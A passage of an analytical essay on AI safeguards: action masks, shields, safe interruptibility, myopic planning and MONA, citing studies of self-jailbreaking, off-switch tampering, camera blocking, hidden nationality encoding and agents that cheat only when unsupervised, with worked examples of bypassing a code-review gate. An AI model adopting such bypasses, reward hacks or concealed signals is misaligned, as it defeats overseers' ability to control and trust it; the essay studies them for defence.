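His interlocutor doubted it. Touching a stove is one simple act, while deception takes many forms, so training would make the AI flinch at whatever crude signs of deception the developers had managed to define. To develop a general desire for honesty from these flinches, the AI would first have to notice them, investigate them and work out what they were for, as the AI in the story does with its stalled thoughts. By then it would also have noticed that the flinches interfere with its other goals, and the interlocutor thought it would more likely treat them as obstacles than adopt their purpose as its own.

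Byrnes accepted that this could happen but not that it was inevitable. Honesty makes the engineering harder, and the engineering makes honesty harder, so he saw no built-in reason for the engineering to win. Two competing desires can also stay in balance. His example was an agent that maximizes

log(A) + log(B),

where A is how much it achieves of one aim and B how much of the other. Suppose that the agent has T hours, spends t of them on A at a rate a, and spends the rest on B at a rate b. It then maximizes log(at) + log(b(T − t)). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/t = 1/(T − t), so t = T/2 whatever the two rates are. An agent that became a thousand times better at engineering would still spend half its time on honesty. If it maximized A + B instead, it would spend all its time on whichever aim paid more per hour. Nor does the agent have a reason to rewrite itself so as to drop B, because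 its successor would let B fall towards zero, and log(B) would then fall without limit.

Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing A × B. In the software example, let B be 1 for a plan that fully respects review and 0 for an open bypass. Switching off the gate is then worth 9 × 0 = 0, so the agent goes through review even when the reviewers are busy and the reviewed plan is worth only 2. Agent C, with its flat deduction, bypassed review in that case. But the balance protects honesty only as the agent measures it. Suppose the agent's idea of a bypass is slightly off, and it gives relabelling a B of 0.7. Relabelling is then worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. The agent still chooses review when the reviewed plan is worth its normal 6, but it chooses relabelling when the reviewers are busy and that value falls to 2.

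The interlocutor's last argument, about this measurement, was that simple training signals are more likely to instil a concrete goal such as "invent nanotechnology" than a rule such as "don't deceive anyone", which prohibits a large class of behaviour with irregular boundaries. A third participant pointed out that models have learned to write poetry, which nobody can define either. The interlocutor answered that a borderline poem does no harm, but a capable system with a slightly wrong idea of deception could do a great deal of harm.

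Byrnes agreed that punishing an AI for deception has a weakness. If deception is unpleasant for the AI to think about, checking whether a plan might be deceptive is unpleasant too, and the AI will tend not to check. For much the same reason, people avoid thinking about how their plans could fail. He suggested rewarding good behavior instead of punishing deception.

Byrnes gives a good reason to think that honesty can survive in a capable AI, and his interlocutor gives a good reason to think that trained reflexes alone won't be enough. Neither shows what training would produce. But Byrnes concedes much of the case that a planner can't avoid considering ways around its safeguards, because the honest AI he describes keeps checking its plans for deception and so has to think about deception often.

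### Restated problems in current language models

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied language models that refused harmful requests until developers gave them further training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. In roughly 20% to 60% of those failures, the model had talked itself out of refusing in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested that.

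Nobody had trained the models to make these excuses, and the training data for one of them contained none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user". The models could still recognize harm, since more than 85% of these chains of thought also identified the request as harmful. To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach took 102 cases and regenerated each excusing sentence until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences had raised an internal measure of the model's willingness to comply, while the replacements barely changed it.

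This is fairly good evidence that general training in reasoning can weaken an inhibition by giving the model new ways to describe a request. It supports Soares only in part. The models were free to think about the harm, so they didn't have to rebuild a forbidden thought from permitted ones, and the safeguard they overcame was a refusal to help a user, not a check on their own plans. The reasoning training had also made at least one model more compliant before its chain of thought began. Only about 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety brought one model's refusals back above 95%, although about 37% of its safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained excuses. Soares expects inhibitions to be easy to train into weaker systems, so this easy repair is compatible with his view but isn't evidence for it.

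Other experiments differ on how much a trained restraint depends on the way a question is presented. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions when instructed to. Without the instruction, its accuracy on those questions fell to zero. By contrast, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the conversational framing didn't significantly reduce refusals on requests from public benchmarks, but changing the content of the request did.

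Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, faces a similar problem. A model that no longer answers a question directly may still be able to infer the answer from other things it knows. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sorts such inferences into six kinds and tests for each. A model might recover a fact by chaining several others together, by applying a general rule to a particular case, or by ruling out the alternatives. These routes exist as a matter of logic, so Soares is right that deleting a conclusion doesn't delete the means of reaching it. That doesn't establish whether a model would take any of them without a question to prompt it.

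The idea that an AI might treat an inhibition as a fault has a partial parallel in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while artificially boosting an unrelated concept inside the model, which made the answers drift off topic. Occasionally, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and started again with a better answer, even though the boosting continued. It did this successfully in 3.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. When the prompt told it to stop and correct itself if it noticed it was going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%.

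The model need not have detected any tampering to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues found that it also did so without tampering when they started its answer with off-topic text, so it was probably reacting largely to the text already in its answer. This fits the laboratory story quite well, since the AI there also has no information about its inhibition and reacts only to work that has gone wrong. But the experiment forced an irrelevant topic on the model, whereas an inhibition keeps a relevant one out, which leaves much less in the text for a model to react to. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could undo interventions that developers make for safety, because the model cannot distinguish these from hostile ones.

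## The case for removing forbidden actions before the search begins

The kind of training Soares criticizes teaches an AI to break off certain thoughts but leaves it with all its options. Engineers can instead remove options. A planner builds its plans from a list of actions, and if no sequence of those actions has a certain effect, no search will find a plan that does, however long or clever the search is. For example, the move generators in chess programs produce only legal moves, so a program never has to evaluate and reject a diagonal rook move. These programs now play far better than any person, and they still don't propose illegal moves.

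The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises only if a plan similar to the forbidden one is still available, and a short list of actions may not contain one. Even if a planner reassembled a forbidden thought from permitted ones, as in the laboratory story, it would have no way to act on it. Agent B, whose only actions are "submit for review" and "deploy", would send its change to review even if engineers gave it a million times more computing power.

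### Budgets and masks

Most of the formal work on restricting actions concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards behind the power-seeking theorems. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

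E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process assigns a cost to unwanted events. The agent maximizes its return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d, so occasional violations are allowed. Suppose that each bypass of review has a cost of 1 and that d is 0.05. The best policy then goes through review 95% of the time and switches off the gate the other 5%, for an average of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 9 = 6.15 points. To find this policy, the agent has to work out which bypass earns the most points within the limit. Expected cost is a poor measure of how bad the worst cases are. An agent that bypasses review a hundred times in one run out of two thousand, and never in the others, also has an expected cost of 0.05.

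An action mask is stricter, because it gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write the resulting policy as

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is permitted in state s, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that π gave to the permitted actions, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Say that the deployment agent would start by switching off the gate with probability 0.4, relabelling the change with probability 0.3, deploying with probability 0.2 and submitting for review with probability 0.1. If the engineers mask the gate switch, Z is 0.6, and the probability of relabelling rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If they mask relabelling too, Z is 0.3, and the agent submits for review with probability one third and deploys with probability two thirds. The masked actions will not come up however many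 plans the agent draws.

Masking only the gate switch reduces the 84 plans in the software example to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. The best of them relabels the change and deploys it, for 8 points. Masking relabelling as well leaves 14 plans, and the reviewed plan wins with 6 points. An incomplete mask therefore has the same weakness as an incomplete list of penalties. A complete mask is better than agent C's deduction in one respect, because the planner cannot choose a bypass however much review lowers a plan's score.

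### How to build a shield

Whether an action is safe often depends on when the agent takes it. Deploying is fine only after review, for example, so a fixed list of forbidden actions is too crude. A shield is a component that works out, for each state, which actions the agent can take without risking a violation later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to compute one, using the example of a hot-water tank with an inlet valve.

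The engineers first write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at every step or at the next one. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The requirement doesn't cover energy use, which the agent should learn to keep low.

The second step is to build an abstract model of the environment. It leaves out the heater and covers only how the water level can change. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The engineers don't need to know the exact flows, or how likely each value is, as long as the real flows stay within these limits.

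The requirement and the model together define a game between the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the model allows, and then the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if the requirement is ever violated. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can keep the requirement satisfied forever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm can find this region by working backwards. It first discards the states that already violate the requirement, then repeatedly discards any state in which every available action might lead to a discarded one, until no more can be discarded.

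Finally, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region. It will not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. A rule that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, because no single step from there causes an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

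Engineers can apply the same method to the review gate by requiring that "no unreviewed change ever goes live". The shield then forbids deploying an unreviewed change when the gate is off or the change is labelled "exempt". This removes 16 of the 84 plans. Of the remaining 68, eleven get the change live, all of them after review, and the best is still worth 6. But the shield lets the agent switch off the gate, because the agent could still submit the change for review afterwards. Suppose the engineers keep the same requirement but add to the model a second program that might deploy the change at any moment. Switching off the gate before review could then lead to a violation that the agent cannot prevent, so the shield forbids it.

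### Limiting the options or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which in effect creates a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe.

Both kinds of shield prevent the same violations, but they differ in what they let the agent consider. With a post-posed shield, the agent can go on proposing the unsafe action and even prefer it. If training credits the unsafe choice with the reward earned by the shield's replacement, the agent has no reason to stop making that choice. Engineers can penalize unsafe choices instead, but the final policy may still include them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and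 the shield carries out the first safe one. This deliberately selects the nearest unblocked strategy, and whether that is harmless depends on the shield classifying every action correctly.

A preemptive shield comes closer to an agent that never considers the violation, but only if the mask applies throughout planning. A planner that simulates several steps ahead could choose from its full list of actions in those steps and have the mask applied only when it acts. It could then form a plan that includes a forbidden action and have to find an alternative when it reaches that step. To prevent this, engineers must apply the shield to every state the planner simulates.

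In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield, which blocked unsafe actions, took two seconds to construct and was told only which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which improved with practice but was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In a separate test on a 9-by-9 grid, a shielded agent reached the highest reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not.

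Safety is harder to guarantee when the environment is random and no action is entirely safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) calculate each action's risk, the probability of an eventual safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their preemptive shield masks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. They tested it on an agent that had to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. They trained the agent five times for each setting. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

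The threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that took a hundred independent risks of 1% would have a violation in about 63% of runs, even though the shield would allow every action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent one allowance for the whole run. The agent starts with a maximum probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state and divides it among the possible next states. It must assign each state at least the lowest risk achievable from there. Any policy that follows these rules keeps the total risk at or below p, both during and after training.

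The tests covered several small worlds and a version of Pac-Man whose safety model alone had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit, which was 1% in Pac-Man, and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained learning. This is good evidence that shields can work in problems of moderate size. But the guarantee only limits how often violations happen, so for any p above zero, the agent may still choose an action that sometimes leads to one.

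When every action is too risky, Pranger and Könighofer's shield offers the least risky ones. Otherwise, the agent would have no action available, which can be the most dangerous outcome for a car or a robot.

### What agents learn when their actions are overridden

A mask or a shield can also change what an agent learns. An agent that loses reward whenever someone overrides it may learn to avoid being overridden. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier research in which an agent learned to produce inputs that caused a trained filter to wrongly allow its actions.

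Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 as "safe interruptibility". They wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. According to Langlois and Everitt's summary of their results, the common algorithm Q-learning and a modified version of another algorithm, Sarsa, ignore interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't.

The reason is in how these algorithms update their estimates. Each keeps a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards a target. With R as the reward for the step and s′ as the next state, the targets are

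Q-learning: R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: R + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action.

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best action next, so a later override doesn't lower the estimate. For Sarsa, the effect of an override depends on which next action the algorithm uses. Langlois and Everitt distinguish Virtual Sarsa, which uses the action the agent's own policy would pick, from Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action carried out after any override. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best in a world without overrides. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account, so it can learn to steer towards situations where overrides obstruct it less.

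Their proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Occasional interruptions still allow this, but a permanent mask doesn't, because the agent never takes a masked action and so never learns its value. The result therefore applies best to safeguards that intervene only some of the time.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small simulated world. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can then do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which earns −3. An agent that chooses reality and always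 works honestly earns an average of 1.8.

The researchers also tested evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
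| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well when the supervisor checks it and cheats when its actions have real consequences. A policy with this pattern earned more than the others, and the method does not require the agent to predict what the supervisor will do. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their agents try to cheat openly and the supervisor can see that the scoring is flawed.

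Leike, Martic and colleagues had earlier tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, with an off-switch in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent's shorter route to its goal passed through a cell where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted, which left it stuck until the episode ended. A longer route crossed a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, avoided the button only after the researchers made sure that it learned from the action carried out, not the one it had proposed.

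In another of their worlds, the agent could drink whisky worth 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking made it move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update rule avoided it. Langlois and Everitt later tested their algorithms in the off-switch world and a smaller version of the whisky world. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but interfered with the off-switch. An algorithm that ignores every change to its actions ignores damage to itself as well as human intervention. Engineers can avoid this by deciding, case by case, which changes the algorithm should treat as part of the world.

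Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether its learning target includes their effects. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa contradicts that explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. All of these worlds are tiny, and the proofs are for agents that can store a separate value for every state and action. The results still show that an agent can learn from reward without acquiring a reason to evade a safeguard, which is easy to overlook given the argument from thorough search.

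### Effects outside the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply at least an approximate account of when each action is unsafe, though with a shield this can be the designer rather than the agent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the designer's knowledge of how the environment can become unsafe a strong assumption.

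In the method by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the controller counts as having won the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically reasonable, since a proof can't cover an environment that breaks its assumptions. But a tank with an unexpected leak could lose its protection just when it needs it. Engineers would want an alarm, or a fixed safe action, for that situation.

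The model may also cover too few future steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a Pac-Man agent whose shield calculated risks over the next ten steps. The shield often rescued the agent and raised its scores, but it couldn't prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding it. Each move's risk was acceptable over ten steps, and by the time the shield could detect the trap, the agent had no safe way out. A short-horizon shield therefore differs from a short-horizon planner, whose own goals extend no further than its horizon.

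Even a complete list of actions may leave out some of their effects. Participants in an online discussion of goal-directed AI argued about this, using chess as an example. One observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up processing power. Another thought that a program searching through chess moves would never find that strategy, though one that evolved by trial and error might.

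A third participant described how it could happen in AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible moves with guidance from a neural network. If the programmers forget to limit the search's memory, the computer may run out. The operating system often then shuts down a program to free some memory, and it may not choose the one causing the trouble. If it shuts down a different program, AlphaZero has more memory, searches more widely and evaluates positions better. If the network can detect the improvement, training could reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game until memory runs out. This could happen even though the network never represented the other programs and never had "shut down a program" among its options.

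The story is hypothetical, and the participant conceded that the benefit might be too faint for AlphaZero's network to learn from. Another participant replied that the story depended entirely on details of memory management, and that a programmer who thought of them could prevent the problem with a simple cap. This is a fair point about memory, but it relies on the programmer thinking of the right detail, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised with his example of the computer that sends phone signals.

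The participant who doubted that a move search could do this is right that the program wouldn't plan it, since it still proposes only chess moves. In the story, it happens as a side effect of running the search. Removing actions from a list prevents a planner from proposing them, but its other actions, or its calculations, could still interfere with the safeguard.

### Actions that contain other actions

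Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden result. Suppose engineers mask the gate switch but let the deployment agent copy files and restart services. If the gate reads its settings from a file when it starts, the agent can copy an old settings file over the current one and restart the gate. Both actions are ordinary maintenance. With twenty permitted actions, there are 64 million six-step plans, too many to check by hand. Unlike a mask that only lists forbidden actions by name, a shield can detect the combination if its model includes the settings file.

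Some single actions are just as hard to assess. An agent that can run any program it writes has one action, "run this program", that covers everything the computer can do. With only the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, it can write more than 10¹⁹⁷ different texts of 100 characters. Most of them aren't working programs, but if one of the working ones switches off the gate, masking the separate action "switch off the gate" doesn't protect it.

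No procedure can inspect every program before it runs and block exactly those that would switch off the gate. By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will switch off the gate. Given any program Q that doesn't touch the gate, we can write a new program that runs Q and then switches off the gate. The new program switches off the gate only if Q finishes, so a perfect checker's verdict would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

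The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but engineers can use a conservative one, which approves a program only if it can prove the program harmless. Such a checker rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. For example, it might approve only programs in a small language that can do arithmetic and sort lists but has no command for changing files or using the network. Engineers can also run a program on a separate machine with no connection to the gate. In both cases they have a whitelist, a list of what the agent may do, with everything else forbidden by default. The agent therefore loses some useful actions along with the dangerous ones.

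Whitelists also avoid the main problem with blacklists, which is that the agent can take any dangerous action the engineers forgot to list. If they leave a harmless action off a whitelist, the agent is only less useful, and somebody will probably notice and complain. Engineers can still whitelist an action that does more than they realize, such as copying the settings file.

Language-model agents are harder to restrict in this way because they work by generating text. Developers can choose which tools such an agent can use, and the software around the model can refuse every other request. An agent whose only tools were "submit for review" and "deploy" could do no more than agent B. But it could still write a complete plan for switching off the gate in its chain of thought, so it would have considered the circumvention even though it couldn't carry it out. Developers can also set the probability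 of particular words to zero, but this does little to keep the idea out, since an agent that can't write "gate" can write "the check before deployment".

For many tasks, developers also want the agent to have a command line, which again gives it the action "run this program". A formal shield for such an agent would need a model of everything its programs could affect. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state of its model explicitly, which they say limits it to small state spaces. Nobody could write such a list for an agent with internet access.

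Engineers can still shield the part of the system that matters most. That part has only sixteen states, determined by four yes-or-no facts: whether the change has passed review, whether the gate is on, whether the change is labeled "exempt" and whether it is live. A shield inside the deployment service could cover all of these states and block any unreviewed change from going live, whatever programs the agent runs elsewhere. The agent could still consider ways to bypass review, but the guarantee would hold as long as the agent had no other way to put a change live and could not alter the shield or the review record.

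## The case for limiting how far ahead a planner looks

A shield around a deployment service leaves the agent free to do almost anything elsewhere. Engineers could also leave the agent's actions unrestricted and limit which consequences it counts. Getting around a safeguard usually takes effort now and benefits the agent later. For example, an agent that disables its off-switch benefits only if it is still running when someone would have stopped it. If the agent doesn't count later benefits, it has no reason to make the effort.

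### Horizon, depth and discounting

Engineers can make a planner short-sighted in three ways. They can give it a short horizon, so that rewards after a certain number of steps don't count. They can make its search shallow, so that it never examines long plans, though it may still count rewards that arrive after a short plan ends. Or they can make it discount heavily, so that it examines long plans but gives each reward less weight the later it arrives.

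Suppose the deployment agent now has to log in as an administrator before it can switch off the gate or relabel a change. Logging in deducts 1 point, and the other deductions stay the same. The best bypass takes three actions (log in, switch off the gate, deploy) and scores 8 points, while the reviewed plan takes two actions and scores 6.

With five actions, there are 30 plans of one or two actions, and only "submit for review, then deploy" gets the change live. A planner whose search stops at two actions chooses that plan and never proposes a bypass. A planner that examines longer plans but has a two-step horizon, meaning it counts rewards only for the first two steps, may well propose the bypass. It scores the bypass at −2 because it counts the points lost by logging in and switching off the gate but not the 10 points that follow, so it also chooses review. A planner that examines three-action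 plans and counts all their rewards switches off the gate.

Discounting protects the gate much less reliably. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the reviewed plan is worth −4 + 10γ and the bypass is worth −1 − γ + 10γ².

| γ | Reviewed plan | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The agent prefers review only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.6. A more patient agent accepts the bypass's extra step because the bypass loses fewer points overall. A less patient agent also prefers the bypass, because review takes away 4 points at the very start, and below about 0.37 neither plan is worth starting. Because review requires effort now for a later reward, impatience can work against the safeguard. For the same reason, an agent that looks only one step ahead would never submit anything for review.

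The two-step limit works here only because the reviewed plan is shorter than the bypass. Suppose the reviewers start asking questions, which the agent has to answer before it can deploy. Answering costs nothing, but the reviewed plan now takes three actions, and a two-step planner can't find any way to get the change live. If the engineers extend the limit to three steps so that the agent can do its job, it finds the bypass, which is still worth 8 points against 6 for review. In this example, a limit of H steps protects the gate only if

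length of the reviewed plan ≤ H < length of the shortest bypass.

To choose H, engineers have to know how long the shortest bypass is, including bypasses nobody has thought of. The limit can also fail if the agent has already done the preparation. For example, if it has logged in as an administrator for another job, it needs only two more actions, switching off the gate and deploying, to earn 9 points.

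### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that optimizes only for the current step won't prepare a way around its safeguards, but it won't prepare anything else either unless its foresight comes from somewhere else. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) suggest getting that foresight from whoever oversees the training. The agent stays myopic, or short-sighted, while the overseer judges how useful each step will be later.

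The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. It is multi-step if it takes at least two actions that earn the score only in combination, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

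where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking a in state s, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards. A purely myopic agent maximizes r(s, a) alone. MONA instead maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

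Say that the overseer of the deployment agent approves each action by the number of points they expect to follow it. After a submission for review, they expect the 10 points for a live change. After an administrator login, they expect 6, because the change still has to go through review. Submitting is then worth −4 + 10 = 6 and logging in is worth −1 + 6 = 5, so training favors submitting. The overseer doesn't need to know that an administrator can switch off the gate. (Trying to deploy too early costs nothing and leaves the same 6 points to come, so the overseer also has to mark down wasted steps slightly.)

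MONA changes which behavior training rewards, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can think about. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained this way may understand a bypass and be able to reason about it, though training would not have rewarded it for preparing one. They also note that myopic training can produce behavior that is coherent over long periods. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), yet they write coherent paragraphs. MONA therefore aims to keep agents from choosing a bypass, and any effect on whether they propose one is indirect.

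Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which events can affect which rewards to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the next state, the next reward and the overseer's approval of its action. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Experiments with MONA

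Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In each, the researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step could affect what the model learned to do in the first.

In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its own code could easily pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs of each kind.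 Both kinds of model tried writing very simple tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

The other task involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio, and when she was listed as English, it said she had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost nothing. When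 the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

The monitor probably did not cause the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden signal between two steps and that MONA can prevent it.

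In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent in a small grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. As with the review gate, a suitable limit exists only if the intended task needs less foresight than the hack.

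An appendix reports a less successful test, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the grid world and replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In Heath's analysis of the results originally released for neural-network agents, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9%. These figures confirm what the original data show, but they don't come from new training runs.

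Heath built the learned overseer from two models, which predict the probability of intended behavior and the probability of hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. This overseer also needed labeled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognize one.

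### Distant payoffs in a value estimate

A shallow search is often combined with a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from the state where the search stops. Chess programs use one to judge the position at the end of each sequence of moves they examine. With a good enough estimate, even a one-step search takes the whole future into account.

In the review example, an administrator can switch off the gate and deploy for 9 points, so an accurate estimate gives the logged-in state a value of 9. Logging in is then worth −1 + 9 = 8, while submitting for review is still worth 6. A one-step planner with this estimate logs in without ever generating the plan to switch off the gate. It uses only the estimated value of being logged in, which it may have learned from earlier runs. A log of the plans it considered would show one ordinary action, logging in.

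The mathematics of MONA supports this strong objection to shallow search as a safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step optimization finds a policy that is best over the whole task if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy. They present this as evidence that MONA agents can be highly capable. But if the best policy under the reward function is to bypass review, a MONA agent with this approval will bypass it.

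MONA's protection therefore depends on where the estimate comes from. The careful overseer expected 6 points after a login, while an estimate learned from results would be 9. To test what happens when approval depends on results, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary in the loan task the score that a separate, unchanging copy of the model earned when it used the summary to decide on the loan. The training was still myopic, but the hack returned. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to it.

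A less capable forecast can still be useful. In another of their theorems, an action's approval is the value of continuing as a given expert would after it, and the agent does at least as well as that expert. If the expert always goes through review, a login leads to 6 points and training doesn't favor it. The agent can then improve on the expert's individual steps without adopting plans the expert would never follow.

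### One-step circumventions and accidental preparation

MONA cannot prevent a circumvention that takes a single step. If the gate is already off for maintenance, deploying an unreviewed change earns 10 points at once, while submitting it for review is worth only 6. The overseer has to recognize the unreviewed deployment as bad and deduct more than 4 points for it. Similarly, in the programming task, a model can write code that checks for the expected test cases and returns the right answer for each.

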